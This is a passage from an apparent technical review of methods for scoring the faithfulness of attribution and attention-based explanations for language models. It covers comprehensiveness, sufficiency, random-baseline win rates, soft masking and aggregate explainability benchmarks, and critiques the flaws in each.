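| AttnLRP | Values and modified gradients from the whole network | Yes |
| CAGE | Scores from another attribution method | Depends on that method |

Rollout, flow and MACS combine attention weights in different ways, but all assume that a token matters more if it receives more attention, directly or through other positions. Norm-based analysis does not rely on this assumption, though it shows what an attention block passed on rather than why the model gave a particular answer.

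AT2 needs only attention weights to score a new text, but its scores estimate the effect of removing a sentence. Attention weights are useful here only as far as they predict that effect, and any other quantity that predicted it better could replace them.

In gradient methods and AttnLRP, attention weights are one factor among several, and a token with a large weight can receive a score of zero or below. Grad-ELLM replaces the weights with rescaled matches between queries and keys. CAGE doesn't need attention weights, and it didn't use them in most of Walker and Ewetz's comparisons.

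## How the faithfulness of an explanation is scored

Much of the evidence for the corrected attention methods comes from tests in which researchers remove the tokens that a heatmap marks as important, or keep only those tokens, and run the model again. If the output depends on those tokens, removing them should change it a lot, and keeping only them should change it little. But changing only how the tokens are removed can make the same attention heatmaps look faithful in one test and worse than random in another.

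### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Both scores rate a rationale, the small set of tokens that an explanation marks as most important. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the rationale alone and $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and let *m* be the model's probability for the answer it gave to the full text. Then

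$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the model stays confident when given only the rationale. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to generated text but treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as better.

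Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a classifier that reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and assigns "positive" a probability of 0.78. A heatmap marks *gorgeous* and *seductive*. With only those two words, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06, which is good. To get comprehensiveness, we delete the two words and classify "a witty movie". If the probability is now 0.70, comprehensiveness is only 0.08, because *witty* supports the same answer. If the rationale also included *witty*, only "a movie" would remain, and a probability of 0.52 would raise comprehensiveness to 0.26.

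A heatmap ranks all the tokens, so researchers have to choose how many count as the rationale. They often average scores over several cut-offs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. It scores heatmaps from LIME and Kernel SHAP, partly because such methods had produced more comprehensive explanations than attention in earlier tests.

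DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best scores, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Language models are harder to score because they can still write much the same text from what they learned in training when the relevant sentences are removed. *Sentence-Level Attribution* found that this limited the comprehensiveness scores of every method it tested on short biographies. A low score may therefore mean that the model had learned the fact in training, not that the explanation marked the wrong sentence.

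### When the scores disagree

The two scores can favour different explanations of the same prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for "Not bad, and beautifully acted", and two methods each mark a single word:

| Rationale | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *beautifully* | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
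| *Not* | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

*Beautifully* is the better explanation by sufficiency, since that word alone is enough for the answer. *Not* is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves *bad* with nothing to cancel it.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three common scores. The third is infidelity, which tests the numbers in a heatmap and not just their order. If $\phi$ is the list of importance values, *I* a random change subtracted from the input and *s* the model's score for its answer, then

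$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Infidelity measures the gap between the change in the model's output that the heatmap predicts and the change that occurs, so lower is better. Multiplying every importance value by ten can make infidelity much worse, but it doesn't change comprehensiveness or sufficiency because the top tokens stay the same.

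Shanklin and colleagues don't think that one of these scores must be the right one, because the idea that an explanation should reflect the model leaves open what the explanation claims, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. "These words were enough for the answer" is a claim about sufficiency, while "the model needed these words" is a claim about comprehensiveness. This is a good reason to report both scores, though doing so helps only if each measures its own claim properly.

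### Scores from damaged text

No reviewer would write "Gorgeous seductive" as a sentence, so a classifier's confidence may fall simply because the text is odd, as with leave-one-out. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that the usual statement of this problem, that one can't tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the text caused the drop, was too weak. They reply that for one trained model, the cause is clearly the replacement of the words. A model that had seen such texts in training might respond differently, but it would be a different model.

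They argue instead that the score measures something other than what the model learned to treat as evidence, which is what people expect an explanation to reflect. On inputs unlike any in training, the output also depends on things that nobody means to measure, such as the random values from which training started. They imagine a researcher who explains a model trained to classify single words by replacing each word with a special mask token and comparing the output for the word with the output for the mask. The model never saw the mask while learning the task, so its output for the mask depends largely on its starting values and training settings.

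To find out which ways of removing tokens do the most damage, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded the loss of accuracy. The way in which a test takes tokens out is its intervention operator, and they compared five:

- deleting the tokens, so that the text becomes shorter;
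- replacing them with the mask token;
- blocking attention to them;
- setting their embeddings to zero;
- filling the gaps with words that a language model considers likely, and averaging the predictions over many fillings.

Masking and blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. Setting embeddings to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 percentage points more than masking did, and deletion lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. The likely fillings looked the most natural, but accuracy with them was often more than 10 points lower than with the best operator. This may be due more to their content than to their strangeness, because a fluent filling can contain evidence for a different answer. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how unusual a text is to a model.

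### Training on incomplete text

The most direct remedy is to include incomplete texts in the model's training. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label, keeping between 5% and 50% of its tokens at random. Accuracy on test texts with tokens removed was up to 22.9 points higher than without this training, and the differences between operators almost disappeared. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

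The scores changed a great deal. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they compared methods on standard and retrained models. The scores below are percentage points of probability:

| Method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
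| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |

Anchors looks for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction. It scored better than LIME on sufficiency with the standard models but worse with the retrained ones, so even the ranking of methods can depend on how well a model handles fragments of text.

Besides lowering accuracy, retraining a model on fragments may teach it to rely on different words, and its scores then describe the retrained model. This is harmless if the developer deploys that model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to audit an existing one. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, fine-tunes a model on damaged inputs for the evaluation. According to Basu and Chakraborty, this takes hours for each dataset and measures how faithful the explanation would be if the model understood such inputs, whereas they want to know how faithful it is to the model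 in use.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, makes masking part of the original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by reconstructing texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens have been masked. Texts with missing tokens are therefore the kind of input it was trained on.

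Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for calling an attribution faithful. Validity requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs used in the test. Agreement requires that the importance values predict the effect of an alteration to within a fixed tolerance ξ:

$$\big|\,\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}\,\big| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the model's pre-softmax score for a token, and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change computed from the heatmap alone.

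Training a model with masks makes masking a valid way to test explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that importance scores will agree with the test results. In Steerling-8B, a token's importance is the change in output when a mask replaces it, which is leave-one-out with a substitute the model saw in training. The scores therefore match the test by definition when one token is masked at a time, but they can fail to match when several are masked together. If two words are redundant, leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, so the sum of their scores predicts no change when both are masked, even though the output may change.

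According to the company's own figures, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. These figures cover the whole design, including a layer of human-readable concepts, so they don't show how much masking alone lowers the score. The approach also doesn't make existing models such as Llama easier to test.

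### Random token sets as a baseline

If deleting the four marked words lowers a probability by 0.3, the raw score alone doesn't show whether deleting any four words would have done the same. Basu and Chakraborty's ICE compares each rationale with random sets of words of the same size, applying the same operator, such as deletion, to all of them. Any effect of making the input unnatural should then be similar for the rationale and the random sets, and the user doesn't have to retrain the model.

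ICE first measures score retention, the share of the prediction that survives when only the rationale remains:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

The model's score for its answer is *s(x)* on the full text and $s(x_r)$ after the operator removes or replaces everything outside the rationale. The score on an empty text, $s(\varnothing)$, measures how much the model favours that answer without any text. In the film review example, the full text scores 0.78, the rationale 0.72 and the empty text 0.50, so the rationale retains (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or about 79%, of the full text's increase over the empty text.

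The second step repeats this calculation for 50 random token sets. The rationale's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats. If *gorgeous* and *seductive* beat 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92%. Basu and Chakraborty call win rates above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near random and anything lower anti-faithful. They also compute a p-value by adding 1 to the number of random sets that did at least as well as the rationale and dividing by 51. A win rate of 92% on one text is weaker evidence than it seems, because its p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10.

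ICE uses two operators. One deletes the other tokens, and the second replaces them with tokens drawn from other texts in the dataset, excluding listed words that give away the answer. Replacement preserves the text's length, and Basu and Chakraborty describe it as an in-distribution alternative to deletion. That description seems too favorable, since their example produces the ungrammatical text "gorgeous a seductive an". The model scores that text 0.61, so retention falls from 79% to 39% and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

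A high win rate shows that a rationale is better than chance, which is easy to achieve. Suppose one word decides the answer in a 20-word text, and the rationale contains four words. About 80% of random four-word sets will miss the decisive word, so a rationale that includes it can win at least 80% of the time even if its other three words are useless.

### Attention under two operators

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: the sentiment of film review sentences (SST-2), the sentiment of full reviews (IMDB), the relation between two sentences (e-SNLI) and the topic of news articles (AG News). They used 500 texts per task and kept the top 20% of tokens. The attention scores are averages over all heads and layers. Each cell gives the win rate in percent under deletion, then under replacement:

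| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
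| Mistral-7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention has a win rate of 86.4% under deletion, one of the highest in the table, but 42.6% under replacement, which is worse than random. The gradient heatmaps stay between 83% and 84% under both. The replacement words come from other sentence pairs and may suggest a contradiction of their own, so the lower figure for attention isn't necessarily the correct one.

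Switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the 55% line in 5 of the 28 cases. The rate stayed above the line in 15 cases and below it in 8. On the three tasks with shorter texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of cases, though the gap was usually small (median 1.7 points). On IMDB, replacement gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves little that a model can use.

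Attention therefore does better than chance in most of these cases, even when averaged over every head. This result is more favorable to attention than those of the 2019 experiments, but the test is also easier. It requires only that the top fifth of the tokens matter more to the answer than a random fifth, not that the ranking within that fifth be right or that the weights have any causal effect.

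Under deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 English cases, 14 with gradient heatmaps and 4 with attention. Some gradient heatmaps marked a function word near the start of the sentence, such as *a*, and ignored the adjectives. The count overstates the problem somewhat, because several of the 18 cases may be no different from random. In 9 of them the win rate was between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty publish for other cases extend up to about 5 points either way.

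The comparison also shows that a single heatmap rarely passes a strict test. A separate experiment with BERT tested four methods on five datasets, and in 17 of the 20 combinations, no text had a rationale that was significantly better than random. Part of the explanation may be statistical. The experiment used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 texts in a dataset, none could count as significant unless at least 50 did, so a reported rate of zero may mean that the true rate was below one in ten.

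### Prompts, languages and the unit of removal

The model matters as much as the operator, and no operator is safe for every model. Hase and colleagues found that masking was among the operators that disrupted BERT least, which learns to fill in masked words during pretraining. GPT-2 isn't trained that way, and on 100 film review sentences, its attention heatmaps had a win rate of 59.8% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted tokens but only 12.9% when they replaced them with a placeholder for an unknown word. They regard the masked results as degenerate.

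The wording of the prompt also changed the result. With five prompts for the same sentiment task, the win rate for attention on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. The prompt with the highest win rate also had the lowest accuracy, 52%, which is close to guessing on a two-answer task, so an explanation can be faithful to a model that performs badly.

Across six other languages, attention win rates ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. GPT-2's rate was 15.8% on French reviews but 37.6% on English sentences translated into French, so the low rate on the reviews partly reflects the texts and not just the language.

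Basu and Chakraborty also applied ERASER's kind of score to reasoning that models write out step by step, removing whole steps instead of words. They compared the results with ICE's win rates in 120 cases (10 models, 6 tasks and 2 scores). The two methods gave different results in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%, because removing the chosen steps did great damage but removing random steps usually did even more.

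This confirms that a raw drop means little without a comparison. The exact disagreement rate of 44% is less informative because it depends on the thresholds Basu and Chakraborty chose. They counted a raw score as favourable at 0.5 or above, and a win rate as favourable at 55% or above.

The score also depends on the size of the removed pieces. On 50 school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.13 on ICE's necessity measure when the test removed tokens and 0.80 when it removed whole steps. A reasoning step often still makes sense without a few of its words, so the two tests may measure different things.

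### Soft masking

Another attempt to limit the damage replaces all-or-nothing removal with chance. Zhao and Shan proposed two such scores in 2024, known as Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. They treat a token's importance $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability that the token survives:

$$x'_i = e_i\, x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

A token with an importance of 0.8 keeps its embedding $x_i$ in 80% of random draws and has it set to zero in the rest. The scores use the whole heatmap and don't require a cut-off.

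Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's original probabilities for the next token and those it computes from the altered text. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With $\Delta_0$ for a text in which every embedding is zero, the two scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

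For $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$, the probabilities are reversed, so that important tokens are the most likely to disappear. Higher is better for both scores.

Huang and Chan, who introduced Grad-ELLM, found that these scores reward heatmaps for having large values. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the importance values. If one method gives three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the words have the same ranking and relative importance under both methods. But the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second 0.6, so the first leaves the model with more information and tends to get a better Soft-NS.

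The effect was large on IMDB reviews with Llama. Random importance values kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Attention kept 17 words and scored 0.052, and the gradient kept 21 and scored 0.087. Random values scored higher than six of the seven real methods, all except Grad-ELLM.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every heatmap keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each importance value to a power α, chosen so that the average comes out right:

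$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction removes the advantage of keeping more words, but it also changes the relative sizes of the values in a heatmap. To keep 1.8 of three words, the values 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have to be raised to a power of about 0.305, which turns them into 0.69, 0.61 and 0.50. The other method's values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 already add up to 1.8, so they don't change. Two heatmaps with the same proportions can therefore still get different scores.

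After the correction, random values had the lowest average for sufficiency on both models that Huang and Chan tested, as they should. But they did not have the lowest average for comprehensiveness. On one model, random values averaged 0.779, above attention at 0.768. On the other, they had the best score of all nine methods on film review sentences. Most methods beat random values only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words.

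Soft masking doesn't solve the problem of strange input either, because it sets embeddings to zero, one of the more damaging operations in Hase and colleagues' tests. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) nevertheless chose soft scores for their evaluation toolkit, *EvalxNLP*, because earlier work had found them more accurate than full removal. On film reviews, DeepLIFT scored highest for faithfulness, particularly on the soft scores. The bias may have contributed to that result unless the heatmaps had similar average values.

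### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by building a model for which they already know an important token. Bastings and colleagues proposed such a test in 2022. It resembles the earlier example of a classifier that relies on a double dash, except that the researchers plant the token themselves. They add an artificial token to some training texts so that it determines the label, train the model, and check that the model follows the token on new texts. They then test whether an attribution method ranks the token at the top. A method that does so in 90 of 100 texts scores 0.90.

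The test can judge the heatmap without damaged text. But it covers only one strong, artificial cue, and the correct ranking of the other words by importance is still unknown. Attention may also mark a neighbour of the planted token even when the model used the token itself, because models mix information between positions.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the opposite design. Its models have no reason to associate any word or position with an answer, so a method that consistently favours certain words or positions is itself biased. The study checks whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness give such methods poor scores. The paper predicted that this would be hard, because a model that relies on no particular signal gives the scores little to detect.

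Basu and Chakraborty also checked ICE against cases whose outcome they thought they already knew. In four sentences where the gradient marked a word such as *a* instead of the adjectives, both operators gave a win rate of 0%. This is weak support for ICE, because they judged the heatmaps wrong partly by which words ought to matter, which is a test of plausibility, and because their examples of faithful heatmaps already had high win rates.

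### Raising a score without a better explanation

If a score defines what counts as a good explanation, one can search for the explanation that maximises it. Hase and colleagues tried this with random search, which draws many sets of words, tests each one and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons with the same computing budget. A more efficient method, which starts from ten random sets and improves each one step by step, beat LIME by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness.

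A set of words can score well without being the words the model relied on. On SNLI, random search reached a sufficiency of −1.5 on standard models, meaning the models were more confident with a few words than with the whole text. For models retrained on fragments, it reached 15.4. Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar input because fragments that push the model's confidence to 1 or 0 are easier to find. They accept optimising the scores once a model has trained on fragments. Even then, the same score can't serve as independent evidence that the search worked.

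Some scores can be calculated without a search. One common test checks whether the importance values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to satisfy this condition pass automatically.

Evaluators can also raise a score by choosing the conditions after seeing the results. A longer rationale usually has higher comprehensiveness, because removing more text changes the model's output more. LFM2's win rate for attention on French reviews rose from 64.0% with the top 20% of tokens to 79.1% with the top 50%. Fixing the operator, the prompt and the rationale length in advance would prevent this.

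Such choices matter where the law requires explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposal for selecting those reasons, which compares only lists of a fixed length so that a longer list can't score higher just because it is longer. But the proposal leaves other choices in the procedure open, and Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of ambiguity can let a company pick explanations that are hard to contest.

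## Explainability scores that compare methods and whole models

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and win rates start from a test of a single explanation. A company comparing two language models, or a researcher comparing LIME with attention, may instead want one overall score for each model or method. Several groups published such scores in 2025. These scores measure some useful properties, such as how stable or readable an explanation is, but none of the overall scores includes a test of whether the explanation reflects what the model computed.

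### The case for a single number

Most users reach models such as GPT-4 and Claude through an interface that returns only text, so they can't read the attention weights or compute gradients. In *BELL*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) argue that prompting a model to write out its reasoning is an alternative, because it works on both open and closed models. They work at Infosys, an Indian IT company, and want their score to help people choose models for tasks that demand accountability.

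Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, make a similar argument for methods that need only prompts and outputs. They point out that Anthropic has traced computations inside its own models, but that few outsiders have the access to do the same.

In *AI Explainability Scorecard*, an article on the website of the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, Novack (2025) adds that explainability requirements should depend on risk, so a system for medical diagnosis should have to be more explainable than one that recommends products. Novack also argues, in *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*, that shared criteria let teams compare systems without relying on intuition.

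These are reasonable aims. Whether a score serves them depends on what goes into it.

### Scoring the reasoning a model writes

BELL stands for "Benchmarking the Explainability of Large Language Models". Ahmed and colleagues prompted seven models to write out their reasoning on maths questions, using five techniques. Chain of Thought prompts the model to reason step by step, and Thread of Thought tells it to work through a text in parts and summarise as it goes. Two other techniques combine these with reading the question twice. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that check it, answers them separately and then revises the draft.

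Each technique gets a score, which is an average over all *n* responses:

$$\text{technique score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{coherence}_i + \text{uncertainty}_i + \text{similarity}_i}{3}$$

Coherence is how logical and on-topic a response is. Similarity compares the response with a reference answer by turning both texts into vectors and measuring how closely their directions match. "Uncertainty" presumably means confidence here, since the formula would otherwise give higher scores to less certain models.

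Ahmed and colleagues also compute a hallucination score, which is meant to measure how much a model makes up. It starts from 1 and subtracts 0.8 times an average of quality grades and 0.2 times the average similarity, so lower is better. The overall score for GPT-4 is the mean of its five technique scores and 100 minus its hallucination score:

$$\frac{85.28 + 92.39 + 91.91 + 91.37 + 85.14 + (100 - 19.42)}{6} = 87.78$$

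The same calculation reproduces the other six overall scores to within 0.2 points. The table leaves out the two techniques with repeated reading.

| Model | Chain of Thought | Thread of Thought | Chain of Verification | Hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.28 | 92.39 | 85.14 | 19.42 | 87.78 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 72.91 | 91.73 | 83.08 | 25.07 | 84.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.93 | 90.34 | 88.33 | 26.40 | 83.64 |
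| Llama-3.2 3B | 76.95 | 88.70 | 82.21 | 31.96 | 81.91 |
| Llava-1.6 7B | 58.81 | 86.87 | 82.13 | 25.10 | 79.43 |
| Nemotron-mini 4B | 79.79 | 75.44 | 78.46 | 26.40 | 76.95 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 75.70 | 83.19 | 67.51 | 34.33 | 76.55 |

This procedure doesn't examine the model's computation, or alter it to test whether the answer depends on the written steps. Suppose one model works out a sum step by step, while another has memorized the answer from training and then writes plausible steps that lead to it. If the two texts are identical and the models are equally confident, both get the same score, although only the first model's explanation is faithful.

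The reference answers may also favour GPT-4, because they appear to come from OpenOrca, a dataset with about 1 million answers written by GPT-4 and 3.2 million written by GPT-3.5. Ahmed and colleagues don't say so, but they took their questions from this dataset and mention its answers when they explain the hallucination score. If so, the score compares GPT-4's answers with answers from GPT-4 itself or its predecessor.

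Similarity makes up about 28% of the overall score through the technique scores and another 3% through the hallucination score. An advantage of about 12 points in similarity would therefore account for GPT-4's entire lead over Gemma, but the overall scores don't show whether GPT-4 had one. Similarity is also a poor measure of correctness in maths, because two solutions can use nearly the same words and end in different numbers.

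The scores depend heavily on the prompt as well. Llava scored 58.81 with Chain of Thought and 87.95 with Thread of Thought and repeated reading. This 29-point gap is far larger than the 11 points between the best and worst models overall. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that larger models are superior "in reasoning tasks", and "reasoning" describes what they measured better than "explainability" does.

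### "Attention" scores for closed models

gSMILE does alter what goes into the model. It adapts LIME to generated text by fitting a linear model that predicts how far each altered version of a prompt moves the output:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_j w_j\,\big(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot z_j - \Delta_j\big)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is a list with a one for each word kept in version *j* and a zero for each word changed. $\Delta_j$ is the distance between the new output and the original one, measured by how far the words of one text would have to move, in a space of word meanings, to become the words of the other. The weight $w_j$ is larger for versions closer to the original prompt. The heatmap shows the fitted numbers $\theta$.

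In their abstract, Dehghani and colleagues describe Claude 2.1 as excelling in "attention fidelity", but they didn't examine Claude's attention weights, because gSMILE uses only prompts and outputs. They expand "ATT" as "attribution" in their list of abbreviations but as "attention" elsewhere, and they call the heatmap values attention scores. The only actual attention weights in the paper come from the final layer of an unnamed model in a side experiment.

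What they define as fidelity is how well the linear model predicts the movement of the outputs. They measure it partly with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the linear model accounts for, with more weight on versions close to the original prompt. The results for one question, apparently "What is the meaning of life?", were:

| Altered prompts | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
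| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Of the paper's measures, fidelity comes closest to faithfulness, because it compares the explanation with what the model did. But with 256 altered prompts, the heatmap accounted for less than half of the variation in every model. Part of the drop is because a linear model fits a small sample more easily, but most of it remains after the usual correction for sample size.

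The table doesn't support a ranking of the three models either. With 32 altered prompts, their scores are almost equal, and a separate comparison in the paper gives Claude 0.70 instead of 0.72, which moves it from first place to last. Claude has the lowest weighted error in that comparison, so the ranking also depends on the measure. For GPT-3.5, $R^2$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.71 depending on how Dehghani and colleagues measured distances between texts, and they adopted the combination with the highest value.

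### Agreement with what people expect

Claude came first when Dehghani and colleagues compared heatmaps with the words that ought to matter. For ten prompts and their variations, they gave "critical keywords" a target value of 1 and all other words 0. In "What is the meaning of life?", the keywords are *meaning* and *life*. The researchers don't explain who chose the keywords or by what rule.

One of their measures, the AUROC, is the probability that a heatmap ranks a randomly chosen keyword above a randomly chosen other word. It was 0.88 for Claude 2.1 and 0.84 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. The AUROC measures plausibility, so if a model's answer depended mainly on the word *What*, a heatmap that correctly marked *What* would score lower.

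They then define the faithfulness of the heatmaps as the correlation, across the three models, between these keyword scores and published benchmark accuracy. The correlation is 0.994 for AUROC and about 0.80 for the other two keyword measures. With only three data points, the standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07 even for the correlation of 0.994, and about 0.4 for 0.80.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem, because a faithful heatmap of a bad model should show the model relying on the wrong words, which would lower the keyword score. Dehghani and colleagues also claim that their metrics distinguish models in ways that benchmark accuracy doesn't, but the closer the correlation between the metrics and accuracy is to 1, the less they can do so.

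Human judgement also has a large influence in the framework of Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Their scores rate attribution methods rather than models. They tested six methods on five text encoders trained to classify film reviews and tweets. The results for film reviews on the largest encoder, DeBERTa-xlarge, were:

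| Method | Human agreement | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.9685 | 0.0092 | 0.9895 | 0.5766 |
| SHAP | 0.6625 | 0.2139 | 0.9775 | 0.5448 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.1984 | 0.9124 | 0.9887 | 0.9371 |
| Gradient×input | 0.3133 | 0.3012 | 0.9799 | 0.3942 |
| Grad-CAM, another gradient method | 0.6497 | 0.0367 | −0.9749 | 0.3641 |
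| Attention | 0.0653 | 0.0073 | 0.9999 | 0.0384 |

For human agreement, three machine learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. A method gets credit for a word only if the word has the same rank in both lists:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k)$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 if the two lists have the same word at rank *k* and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of matches among the first *k* ranks. If the experts rank *waste*, *dull*, *slow* and a method ranks *dull*, *slow*, *waste*, the method scores 0 even though it picked the same three words. LIME's 0.9685 is surprisingly high for such a strict measure.

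Like the keyword scores, this comparison measures plausibility. Mersha and colleagues treat it as assessing alignment with the models' decision-making, but it does that only if the models use the same words as the experts.

### Stability and a comparison of attention with itself

Attention did best on robustness, which is the average change in the importance values after a small edit to the text. If $\phi_k$ is the importance of word *k* before the edit and $\phi'_k$ its importance afterwards, the change for one text is

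$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert \phi_k - \phi'_k \rvert$$

This robustness score depends on the scale of the importance values. Dividing them all by ten improves a method's score tenfold without changing any ranking. Attention weights have an advantage because they add up to 1. In a text of 200 tokens, their average change can't exceed 2/200, or 0.01, even if all the weight moves to different tokens. LIME's score of 0.0092 is close to that limit.

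Scale probably doesn't explain the whole result. Attention also scored between 0.0014 and 0.0051 on tweets, which are much shorter and so have a higher limit. Attention heatmaps may well be stable, but stability isn't evidence that they are faithful. A tool that gave every word the same importance in every text would get a perfect 0. If someone inserts *not* into a review and the model reverses its prediction, a faithful heatmap should change.

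Dehghani and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by comparing sets of important words. They add a token to the end of a prompt to test how stable the set is. The score is the number of words that are important both before and after the change, divided by the number that are important before or after it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.62, Llama 3.1 scored 0.45, and Claude 2.1, which did best on the keyword test, scored lowest at 0.44.

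The consistency score in Mersha and colleagues' framework has a more serious flaw. It compares two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values. For each text, it measures how much the copies' attention weights differ and how much their explanations differ. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists of differences.

When the explanation is a display of attention weights, the two lists contain essentially the same numbers, so attention's score of 0.9999 on every model and dataset is expected from the definition. For the other methods, the score measures how closely differences in their explanations follow differences in attention. A follow-up by Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025), describes consistency as alignment with the model's internal attention patterns. Because this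 test assumes that attention shows how a model reasons, its results can't help establish whether that assumption is true.
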